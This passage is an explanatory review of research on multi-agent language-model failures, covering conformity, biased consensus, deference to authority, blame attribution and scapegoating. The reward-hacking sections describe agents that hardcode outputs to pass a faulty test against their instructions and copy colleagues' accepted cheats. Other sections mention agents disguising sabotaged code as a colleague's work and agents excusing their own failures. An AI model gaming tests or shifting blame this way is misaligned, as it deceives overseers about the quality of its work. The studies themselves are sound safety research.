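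It is less clear whether these populations are "misaligned". The researchers call a population misaligned when it ends up on the opposite side from the one it reaches after an even start. Many of the pairs are contested political questions, and some are matters of taste, so this outcome need not harm anyone. They also estimated each model's bias from the choices it made when among other agents, which may differ from what it says when alone. The curve kept its shape across five wordings of the prompt, but the wording changed β and *h* enough to move some pairs in or out of the range, so the percentages are rough.

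### Debates that lock in a bias

Developers often have agents debate a question because discussion can correct errors, but it can also turn a mild shared bias into a firm consensus. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) tested this on two practical tasks. In one, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each proposed a portfolio of shares, read the others' proposals and revised their own over seven rounds. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from GPT-4 and judged which was better.

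The result depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At low temperatures, the agents' initial leaning became the group's consensus within one or two rounds. The portfolios concentrated on US companies, and the judges favoured answers from their own model. Preferring US shares is not a mistake in itself, but the portfolios also earned lower returns relative to the market. The judges agreed less often with human ratings. Groups at higher temperatures were less likely to settle on their initial leaning.

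Okawa explains this with a version of the equation for magnets. A biased consensus becomes likely when

strength of conformity × number of other agents each one sees ÷ temperature

is greater than about 1. Randomness keeps some agents disagreeing, so the others never see a unanimous group. De Marzo and colleagues found that temperature made little difference, but they tried only values from 0.1 to 0.5, while Okawa's ran from 0 to 1.5. The two results are compatible if all of their settings were low enough for conformity to dominate.

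Okawa used the equation to design a remedy, which was to give the members of a group different temperatures. These groups showed less bias on both practical tasks and performed better than groups with a single temperature.

Agents are not always drawn towards the majority. On a task about gender stereotypes, Okawa estimated a negative conformity strength for the GPT models, meaning they were not drawn to the others' choices as agents usually are. DeepSeek's model conformed the most. Conformity therefore has to be measured for each model, and a result from one task may not carry over to another.

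### Facts that only one agent has

Following the majority makes sense when the others know more, but it is riskier when each agent has evidence that the others lack. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know candidate A's three strengths. Candidate B has four strengths, each known to a different agent. Every agent therefore knows of three strengths for A and one for B, so all four favour A before anyone speaks. If the strengths are equally important, B is the better choice, but the agents can't all see this until each has mentioned the strength of B that it knows.

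Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. Stasser and Titus introduced it in 1985 to study how groups of people pool information. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of later studies, in which groups spent much more time on facts that everyone knew than on facts only one member had. These groups were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

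A group may fail such a task because its members did not pool their facts or because the question was too hard. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses two checks to separate these explanations. Agents with all the facts should answer correctly at least 80 per cent of the time, to confirm that the task is solvable. Agents with only their own facts should answer correctly at most 20 per cent of the time before they talk, to confirm that they need one another's information.

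Anthropic's hiring test, described earlier, was a hidden profile. Only groups of Mythos 5 usually chose the better of the two options. The other models' groups did so in at most 36 per cent of episodes, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected by chance, because the facts that all members had pointed to the wrong option and discussion usually failed to correct this. Anthropic notes that the result matches research on people, who either never mention their private facts or stop pressing them once a consensus has formed.

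An agent that trusted every lone dissenter would do better with a hidden profile but would be easier to deceive. Another of Anthropic's experiments shows this danger. An agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could detect the liar. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Agents need to judge when a source deserves trust, which they cannot learn from a general instruction to be more trusting or more sceptical.

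### Outvoted experts and senior colleagues

Huang and colleagues tested whether a majority can prevail over members with better evidence. Ten agents assessed a false news story. Seven quickly gathered popular coverage, which supported the story, and three checked specialist sources, which contradicted it. Another agent read their reports and gave a verdict in each of five rounds. In six of ten runs, it judged the story true in the final round.

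The seven agents all relied on popular coverage, so their agreement was weaker evidence than seven independent checks. The agent giving the verdict may have counted each report as independent evidence. But the researchers did not run a version without the majority, so we can't tell whether the number of agents or the popularity of the story misled the agent giving the verdict.

Their second experiment separates these influences better. A moderator had to choose between two remedies for a phone that overheated and drained its battery. Software engineers had diagnosed a bug and correctly recommended a patch. Analysts had read customer reviews and wanted to slow the processor. The researchers varied which group was larger, with seven members against three, and which remedy the moderator favoured at the start.

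When the moderator began with the wrong remedy and the engineers were in the majority, it switched to the right one in three of four runs. When it began with the right remedy and the analysts were in the majority, it switched to the wrong one in all four runs. There were few runs, but they suggest the majority could change the moderator's mind for better or worse.

A colleague's reputation can have a similar effect. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, five agents handled a medical case in sequence. The second agent proposed a treatment based on clinical guidelines. The researchers had instructed the third to play a senior clinician and reason in a biased way, and it proposed a worse treatment. An auditor and a summariser then read both proposals.

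When the instructions did not mention the clinician's standing, the final plan followed the guidelines in all ten runs. When the instructions described the clinician to the auditor and the summariser as highly experienced, the final plan followed the clinician in all ten, even though the instructions also warned that authorities can be wrong. With that description, the later agents stopped acting as a check.

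The effect is large, but it comes from one medical case, so it does not show how often agents defer to authority in general. The auditor's role was limited to problems such as allergies and wrong doses, so weighing one treatment against the other was not really its job. Experience is some evidence of good judgement, but it should not have outweighed guidelines that directly addressed the case.

### Copying a colleague's shortcut

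Agents may also copy what their colleagues do, including things their instructions forbid. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions prohibited changing the tests or writing code that treated the test inputs as special cases. If they could not complete the task, they were to stop and explain why.

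Some agents wrote code that returned the answer needed to pass the faulty test. This is a form of *reward hacking*, getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In the first experiment, agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna did this 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it failed. When the record contained a colleague's accepted cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work.

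This comparison probably overstates the influence of colleagues. The record came from the team's own earlier rounds, and some problems may be easier to cheat on than others. On those problems, cheats would appear in the record more often, and agents would also cheat more often for reasons of their own. In a later experiment, Vaid avoided this by deciding in advance how many accepted cheats the record would contain:

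| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example made a large difference for all three models. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But this ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied colleagues' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

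GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate in teams with no cheat to copy was 44 per cent, much higher than the 7 per cent for agents working alone. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that a submission counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in a team that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. The 7 per cent figure is therefore the wrong single-agent baseline for these teams. Much of the cheating came from the instructions, and a colleague's example then raised the rate from 44 to 96 per cent.

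### Permission or a working method?

An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed, or just by showing code that works. Vaid found evidence for both explanations.

Vaid tested whether agents treat acceptance as permission by keeping the cheat the same and changing what the record said about it. When the record said the cheat had been accepted, 96 per cent of agents cheated. When an extra line said that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the colleague, 68 per cent did. This change in behaviour is better evidence than the agents' written reasoning, which often mentioned the acceptance but may not reveal why they acted as they did.

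But 68 per cent is a high rate for a cheat that had led to a penalty. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats, 59 cheated anyway. They could see from the rejection that the cheat was unacceptable, but they could also see from the code how to pass the test.

Some agents may also have taken the acceptance as a sign that the test was sound. When the record included a note that the test was known to be faulty, cheating fell from 86 to 44 per cent with GPT-4.1 and from 61 to 32 per cent with GPT-5.6 Terra. With GPT-5.6 Luna it fell only from 95 to 81 per cent, so this misunderstanding can't account for most of that model's cheating.

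Seeing a cheat accepted could still influence agents when they moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated on the new problem if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. The effect depended mostly on having the earlier conversation in view.

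### Spread through a network

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for those with none.

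Team size alone did not cause the cheating, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty record. The cheat also did not spread on the second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule even though the planted agent cheated there too.

Anderson describes a real incident in 2026 in which OpenAI agents carrying out a cyberattack cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

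### When a peer only talks about cheating

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) found a much smaller effect. The researchers put 1,260 agents running on seven models into 420 teams of three. Each agent had a different programming task with one test that contradicted the instructions. A fourth team member, controlled by the researchers, either wrote in the chat that it had cheated because "everyone does it", wrote that it had reported the problem honestly, or wrote nothing.

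With the cheating peer, 66.2 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 62.9 per cent with the silent peer and 55.7 per cent with the honest peer. The cheating peer had more influence on how agents justified themselves than on whether they cheated. Among agents that cheated, 13.7 per cent of those that read its message claimed that cheating was normal, compared with 3.4 per cent of those with the silent peer.

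Several differences could explain why Vaid's effects were so much larger. Ozer and colleagues' agents read a description of a cheat on another task, while Vaid's agents could open working code for the problem they were solving. Ozer and colleagues also told their agents that they had already failed three times and that their team lead had criticised them. Most of these agents cheated even when the peer was silent, which left less room for an increase. The peer's message made a difference only for models that cheated some of the time, rather than almost always or almost never.

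In both studies, chat messages from honest agents changed behaviour more than messages from cheating agents. In Ozer and colleagues' study, the honest peer lowered cheating by 7.2 percentage points, while the cheating peer raised it by 3.3. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat in the record. The number was almost the same, 53, when the agent that had cheated recommended the cheat in the chat, but it fell to 18 when an honest agent posted a warning.

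Such a warning worked much less well once the cheat had been accepted. In another of Vaid's experiments, all the agents received the same warning about a cheat, and 20 per cent cheated when that cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled "accepted". The warning named the faulty test and repeated the rule, but the record showed the agents that a colleague had broken the rule and had its work accepted.

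## Why does blame fall on the wrong agent?

In Vaid's teams, the shared record showed which agent had cheated. Most team failures are harder to trace, because several agents contribute to them and each sees only part of the work.

Blame can go wrong in at least three ways. In *honest misattribution*, whoever investigates a failure misidentifies its cause. *Self-serving blame* protects the agent that assigns it, as when an agent blames vague instructions for its own mistake. In *deliberate scapegoating*, whoever assigns the blame knows it is undeserved.

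In experiments, AI agents often blame the wrong agent by mistake and show a modest self-serving bias. There is no good evidence yet that they accuse agents they know to be innocent. The closest case is Anthropic's sabotage experiment, in which agents disguised their own code as another agent's work. This could mislead an investigator, but it is not the same as accusing the other agent.

### How should blame be divided?

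Calling blame misplaced requires a standard for where it belongs. Suppose a builder writes faulty code, two reviewers approve it, and either approval is enough to release it. The builder could have prevented the release of faulty code alone, while the reviewers could have prevented it only if both had rejected the code.

A common test for blame is whether the fault would still have happened if one agent had acted differently and nothing else had changed. By this test, all the blame falls on the builder, even though the reviewers could together have stopped the release. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives a starker example. A lake's fish die out if at least 10 of 100 fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects at least 10 others to overfish, so his own catch seems to make no difference, and almost nobody is to blame by this test for a collapse the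 group clearly caused.

They first estimate how much each possible group of agents could have lowered the chance of the bad outcome by acting together, and they reduce the group's blame if doing so would have required a sacrifice. They then divide the blame among individuals using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory. It adds agents to a group one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one adds to the group's ability to prevent the bad outcome. An agent's share of the blame is its average contribution across those orders.

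With a builder and two reviewers, there are six orders:

| Order | Agent that gives the group the power to prevent the fault |
|---|---|
| Builder, reviewer 1, reviewer 2 | Builder |
| Builder, reviewer 2, reviewer 1 | Builder |
| Reviewer 1, builder, reviewer 2 | Builder |
| Reviewer 2, builder, reviewer 1 | Builder |
| Reviewer 1, reviewer 2, builder | Reviewer 2 |
| Reviewer 2, reviewer 1, builder | Reviewer 1 |

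The builder makes the difference in four of the six orders, so it bears 2/3 of the blame. Each reviewer bears 1/6.

The Shapley value is the only division that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the whole group's blame, renaming the agents doesn't change their shares, and if an agent contributes at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large in the first.

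A group's blame also depends on how hard it is for its members to coordinate. If the fishermen had no common language, they could hardly have acted together, and the group's blame would be close to zero. A member who does the right thing can still bear some blame. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee fails to pass a bill that everyone wants. A member who voted for the bill still has a blame score of 0.022, because that member could have put pressure on the others, compared with 0.073 for a member with the same beliefs who voted against it.

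Some philosophers deny that blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, in which no ingredient has a definite share. The calculation is also difficult in practice because it requires knowing what each group of agents could have prevented, and people often disagree about that after a real failure.

### How often do investigators find the right agent?

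*Failure attribution* means identifying which agent, at which step, caused a group's failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts label the responsible component and the decisive step. An AI investigator that could search the full logs named the right component in 65.9 per cent of cases but the right step in only 30.3 per cent. These figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent when the investigator had neither the system description nor the instructions and messages each agent had received. Letting the investigator rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33.3 per cent.

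The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) still found that every method it compared was much less accurate at identifying the step where a failure began than the agent responsible. Much of the difficulty seems to come from having several agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of one of its tests because attribution on them was already nearly perfect.

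Human experts disagree as well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.72 on which component was to blame and 0.64 on which step, before they discussed the difficult cases. Some disagreement about blame comes from different definitions of "responsible", so an investigator that is wrong by one definition may be right by another. Suppose one agent makes up a fact and a verifier fails to catch it. Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the run could still have been saved until the verifier missed the error. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step whose correction would have led to success, which points to the agent that made up the fact. The Shapley value would give each agent half the blame, since either could have prevented the failure alone.

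Researchers can avoid relying on annotators by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark Who&When Pro was built by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping the runs that failed as a result. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. However, inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

### Auditors that repeat an accusation

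An investigator may not have a full log, especially when the agents belong to different companies, and may have to rely on the reports the agents filed. Arslan tested how well this works in a simulated supply chain. Six agents certified raw materials, manufactured the product, inspected it, shipped it, and received it at a distributor and a retailer. In half the runs, a defect entered at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document. Every agent reported whether it had noticed a problem and, if so, which step it suspected. Arslan ran the experiment once with GPT-4.1 Mini as all six agents and once with Claude Haiku 4.5.

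Arslan's preregistered prediction, based on diffusion of responsibility, was that telling agents they shared responsibility for raising problems would discourage them from doing so more as the number of companies in the chain grew. This did not happen in tests with one, three and six companies and 345,600 calls to each model. Both estimates were within 1.3 percentage points of zero, and zero was within each margin of error.

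Agents with individual responsibility distinguished defective chains from clean ones slightly better than agents with shared responsibility, by 3.8 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 5.9 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The advantage did not grow with the number of companies. Arslan had not planned this comparison, and with GPT-4.1 Mini the difference was clear only for the most emphatic of three wordings, so it is weak evidence for diffusion of responsibility.

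A different model then acted as auditor and had to name the step where the defect entered. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Agents' model | Auditor's accuracy from the agents' reports | Auditor's accuracy from the original documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 26.0% | 63.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.2% | 63.3% |

When the auditor read the agents' reports, 95 per cent of the time it named a step that at least one agent had suspected, so it could do well only if the agents' suspicions were good. The suspicions of GPT-4.1 Mini agents were poor because, when a document was missing, they blamed the first step about 95 per cent of the time, wherever the document had gone missing. In 59.5 per cent of cases, none of these agents suspected the right step. In those cases, the auditor found the right step 4.1 per cent of the time when it read the reports, compared with 60.3 per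 cent when it read the documents.

The reports and the documents differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show what misled the auditor. Arslan therefore deleted the reports' "Suspected origin" field, which gave the number of the step the agent suspected, and left everything else unchanged.

| Agents' model | Did any agent suspect the right step? | Accuracy with the field | Accuracy without it |
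|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Deleting the field helped when the agents were wrong and hurt when they were right, because the auditor then lost a useful clue. The net effect is

(share of cases with wrong suspicions × gain) − (share with right suspicions × loss).

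Based on either model's figures, deleting the field improves the auditor's overall accuracy if the agents are wrong in more than about a quarter of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5's agents were wrong in 27 per cent, and deletion left accuracy almost unchanged. GPT-4.1 Mini's agents were wrong much more often, and deletion raised accuracy from 26.0 to 35.5 per cent.

Arslan planned the deletion only as an exploratory follow-up, and both the chains and the defects were artificial, but the benefit held up in later tests with plans fixed in advance. In a simulated software supply chain, when the agents were wrong, deleting the field raised accuracy from 6.8 to 54.5 per cent with GPT-4.1 Mini and from 11.5 to 72.6 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5. It did no clear harm when the agents were right. The field also misled stronger auditors. When GPT-4.1 Mini's agents were wrong, GPT-5 found the right step 5.0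 per cent of the time with the field and 28.1 per cent without it.

The auditor also passed on false alarms. In 7,996 clean runs where no agent reported a problem, it accused nobody. When an agent in a clean run reported a problem by mistake, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4 per cent of runs with GPT-4.1 Mini and 62.6 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5.

For these tests, Arslan told the auditor that there might be no defect. With an earlier prompt, which stated that there was one, the auditor agreed in 62.3 per cent of the clean, silent runs with GPT-4.1 Mini and 83.3 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5. Telling an investigator that somebody must be at fault can be enough to make it blame someone.

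Arslan suggests keeping agents' observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that an auditor can read what the agents saw without reading whom they suspected. *BLADE* (2026) proposes a different safeguard when the full log is available. It examines how each agent used the information passed to it and treats any problems as evidence that a review of the whole run can override.

### Agents as their own auditors

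Because the members of a team know their own work better than an outside auditor does, *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz et al., 2026) tested whether they can find the culprit themselves. Each agent wrote an assessment of its own and its colleagues' behaviour, then voted privately on who was at fault. In other versions, the agents read one another's assessments before voting, with or without questioning one another as well.

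One of the tests used a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, one of which the researchers had made faulty. The table shows how often each method identified it:

| Method | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outside evaluator | 54% | 33% | 40% |
| Agents vote independently | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Agents read all assessments, then vote | 36% | 34% | 54% |
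| Agents also question one another, then vote | 67% | 48% | 50% |

Independent voting worked best. When agents read each other's assessments before voting, much or all of the benefit disappeared. The firm's logs contained a harmless oddity, a data feed with financial results from after the simulated date. Most agents mentioned it in their assessments, but when they voted independently, they usually named the real fault as the most serious problem. After reading that many colleagues had flagged the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent that used this feed, they added that agent to their votes. The analyst received as many votes as the real culprit and often got the blame.

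With DeepSeek, the agents never voted unanimously when they voted independently, but they did in 55 per cent of cases after reading one another's assessments. The result looks like scapegoating, but there is no sign that any agent meant to shift blame. Honest observations about a minor problem became an accusation because the agents saw how many others had made the same observations.

Shared assessments made no significant difference on two other sets of tasks, one with short logs and one set in a rehabilitation clinic, where no innocent agent stood out in the same way. In the clinic tasks, though, letting the agents question one another lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points. The advantage over the outside evaluator may be somewhat inflated, because the vote-counting method always selected the correct number of culprits. This doesn't affect the comparison between independent voting and the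 other two versions, because all three used the same method.

### Do agents excuse themselves?

People often explain their own failures by their circumstances and other people's by their character or ability, a tendency psychologists call *actor-observer asymmetry*. Li, Wu and colleagues looked for it in language models in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026). They wrote 200 records of failures that could be blamed either on the agent or on something outside its control, such as vague instructions. Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent that had done the work and once as an outside auditor.

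In failures involving two agents, models blamed outside causes when they were the actor but blamed the acting agent when they were the auditor in 23 to 31 per cent of cases. They did the reverse in 3 to 10 per cent. If the models were just inconsistent, the two rates should be about equal, so models did tend to excuse themselves.

The tendency was often weaker when the other party was a human user. GPT-5.1 showed it in only 5 of 100 such cases, and in 94 it blamed the agent from both points of view. Reluctance to blame people can also lead to misplaced blame. In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' clinic, a parent who pressed for too many sessions was at least partly at fault in 50 trials for each model. When the agents voted, they identified the parent's part in 31 of these trials with DeepSeek, 5 with GPT-OSS 120B and none with GPT-OSS 20B.

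Li and colleagues deliberately wrote records with no correct answer, so their results show that a model's judgement depends on its role but cannot show which judgement is wrong. They also ran tests in which the cause was known, but the prompts in those tests told the model to act as a "defensive" executor or a critical observer, so some of the bias came from the instructions.

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, measured how much agents favour themselves when dividing credit and blame for joint outcomes. Pairs of agents running on Llama 3.3 70B chose how much risk to take in a foraging game and shared the result. After each round, they divided the credit for a success or the blame for a loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents claimed 0.031 more of the credit for successes than of the blame for losses. The difference was 0.081 among 764 people who had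 played the same game, so the agents favoured themselves less than people did. The effect is small and comes from a single model that is no longer new.

An agent's position in a chain can also produce what looks like self-protection. In Arslan's chains with six companies, GPT-4.1 Mini's agents identified the faulty step 6.1 per cent of the time when the fault lay with their own company and 37.2 per cent when it lay with another. An agent at the faulty step sees the defect in the material it receives, so it suspects an earlier step. The pattern was the same when all the agents belonged to one company, and once Arslan accounted for position, company membership explained nothing.

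The agents in these studies had nothing to lose by accepting blame. The agents in Ma and colleagues' debates faced a threat of removal, but they were not explaining a failure. A better test of self-serving blame would vary the penalty for being at fault and measure whether accusations change.

### When punishing an innocent agent makes sense

A group can also have a reason to punish a member without believing that it is guilty. Suppose three agents share their team's output equally. Each agent that works adds 9 to the output but loses 4 through its effort. If all three work, output is 27 and each ends up with 9 − 4 = 5. If one shirks, output is 18 and each receives 6, but the shirker keeps all 6 because it made no effort. Each agent therefore prefers to shirk while the others work. This is free riding, as in the public goods game, except that the team sees only its total output and can't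 tell who shirked.

In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström proved that no rule for sharing out the whole output can solve this problem (Rasmusen, 1987, *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*). In the example, working is worthwhile only if each agent's pay falls by at least 4 when output drops from 27 to 18. The three agents' total pay would then have to fall by at least 12, but output falls by only 9.

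An agreement that nobody gets anything unless output reaches 27 isn't credible, because if output came to 18, the agents would rather share it than throw it away. They could make the agreement credible by promising the 18 to an outsider, who would insist on receiving it, but the outsider would then profit from their failure.

Rasmusen's *scapegoat contract* keeps the output within the team. If output falls short, the team picks one agent at random, fines it an amount *f*, and divides the 18 and the fine between the other two. An agent that shirks alone has a two in three chance of sharing this money and a one in three chance of paying the fine, so on average it receives

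⅔ × (18 + *f*) ÷ 2 − ⅓ × *f* = 6.

The fine cancels out, so an agent that cares only about its average payoff still prefers the 6 from shirking to the 5 from working, however large the fine is.

The contract works only on risk-averse agents. Suppose an agent minds losing a unit twice as much as it enjoys gaining one. The fine then counts double, so shirking is worth 6 − *f*/3 to the agent, which is less than the 5 it gets from working if the fine is more than 3. With a fine of 12, for example, the agent would rather work for a certain 5 than take a one in three chance of losing 12 and a two in three chance of receiving 15.

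If everyone works, nobody pays the fine, so all three agents can reasonably accept the rule in advance. If one shirks, the fine falls on an innocent agent two times out of three. The threat still works because the gamble itself deters shirking, so nobody has to find out who was at fault. Rasmusen's harsher *massacre contract* works even better. It fines everyone except one randomly chosen agent, which makes the gamble riskier, so a fine of only 1.5 is enough in this example.

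The agents would have to carry out the punishment automatically, because after a shortfall but before the draw, they would all prefer to cancel the gamble and take 6 each. Once they have picked a victim, the others have a reason to insist on the fine.

Two of the contract's assumptions fit teams of language models badly. In Rasmusen's model, output falls short only if somebody shirks. A team of language models can fail even when every agent does its best, and the contract would then regularly punish innocent agents. The contract also assumes that agents have a stable dislike of risk. Okada and colleagues made copies of the same model cautious or bold by changing the description of its personality, so a fine that deters an agent under one prompt might not deter it under another.

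### Who gets singled out?

Delegation can move blame from the one who made a decision to the one who carried it out. Bartling and Fischbacher tested this with people in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). One player could choose between a fair division of money and one that favoured two players at the expense of two others, or could leave the choice to the other favoured player. The losers could then pay to punish. Most of the punishment fell on whichever player chose the unfair division, even when the first player had delegated the choice to the second.

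AI investigators can make a similar mistake. In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' clinic, the outside evaluator gave the exact answer in only 3 of the 180 trials in which the doctor who began the treatment process was at fault. It usually blamed someone later in the process or reported no fault. The agents' own votes were right in 45 of those trials. But blame doesn't always fall on someone later in the process. In Arslan's chains, the GPT-4.1 Mini agents nearly always blamed the first step for a missing document.

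Group membership can also determine who gets punished. Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Punishment onto Minorities*, let people from Slovakia's majority punish an innocent person. Participants treated Roma and majority targets alike when nobody had been harmed. But after somebody had harmed a member of the majority, they punished innocent Roma more than twice as much as innocent members of their own group.

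In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) split eight AI agents into two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, the agents divided points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. Each agent then divided ten more points, and this time it could keep some for itself. Without any history, the group names alone led agents to give members of their own group about 2 points more than outsiders. The history widened that gap by roughly 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of 15 OpenAI models.

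To find out what the agents were learning from this history, Chen replaced it with invented ones. The table shows how many more points agents then gave to their own group than to the other:

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had shared equally | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
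| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most models copied whatever they had seen their group do, even when it favoured the other group. This is better evidence of conformity than of built-in loyalty to one's own group. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity to outsiders much more than favouritism towards its own group. An individual's record could also outweigh group membership. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to an outsider who had been generous than to a member of their own group who had been stingy, while the four smallest still favoured their own group.

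Unlike the Slovak participants, the agents mostly didn't punish innocent individuals for what others had done. After a member of their group was caught cheating, agents on 14 of the 15 models gave the cheater almost nothing but treated the rest of the group about as before. After the other group had excluded, blamed and robbed theirs for five rounds, some models favoured their own group more and other models favoured it less, with no general effect. But these agents were sharing points, not looking for the cause of a failure, and none of their groups had faced a history of prejudice as the Roma have.

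Chen did find that several models, mostly older or smaller ones, gave a cheater from their own group 1 to 4.3 points more than a cheater from the other group. Almost all agents would give up a point to publicly disavow a cheater in their own group, but when the rest of the group excused the cheater, only 44 per cent of GPT-4.1 agents, 42 per cent of GPT-4o agents and 8 per cent of o3 agents did so.

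## What makes these failures more or less frequent?

Most experiments on groups of agents compare a single agent with a group of fixed size. But a group of three can behave differently from a group of a thousand, even when every agent has the same model and instructions.

### Group size and the naming game

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint and colleagues studied populations of widely varying size using the *naming game*, a standard model of how conventions arise. Each step pairs two agents at random, and each agent chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't, then sees what the other chose. Agents remember their last five encounters. Their instructions don't mention a wider population, so they have a reason to match their partners but no reason to bring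 the whole group into agreement.

Running this game with thousands of language models would be expensive, so the researchers simulated the populations instead. Each encounter has four possible outcomes and an agent remembers at most five encounters, so it can have only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then used those probabilities in the simulations. Runs with the models themselves gave closely matching results.

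The study covered four models and eleven pairs of words that touch on social bias. An agent's individual bias is the preference it shows before it has any memories. In populations of 24 agents running on Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o, interaction could amplify a bias, create one or reverse one. Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" agreed on "Mexican" more often than their initial preference would suggest. Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" mostly settled on "African", and agents that leaned towards "straight" over "gay" mostly settled on "gay".

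The researchers call all of these outcomes misalignment in the narrow sense described earlier, meaning that they depart from the agents' own preferences rather than from human values.

A reversal is possible because the initial preference determines only an agent's first choice. After that, its choices depend on how it responds to its memories. As a simplified illustration, suppose 60 per cent of agents start with word A and the rest with word B. Whenever two agents with different words meet, one adopts the other's word, and 55 per cent of the time it is the agent with A that gives way. The table shows how often the whole population ends up with A:

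| Number of agents | Chance of agreeing on A |
|---|---|
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 19% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.03% |

In a small population, a few lucky encounters can lead the agents to settle on A before its slight disadvantage matters. A large population needs many more encounters to reach agreement, and luck averages out over them.

Flint and colleagues found the same trend. GPT-4o populations agreed on "African" about 60 per cent of the time with 3 agents, 72 per cent with 10, 98 per cent with 100 and always with 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen, another of the models, with "Black" and "White".

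For very large populations, the researchers replaced chance with an equation. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents with memory *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent with memory *i* ends up with memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. Then

rate of change of *x*ₖ = −*x*ₖ + Σ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*),

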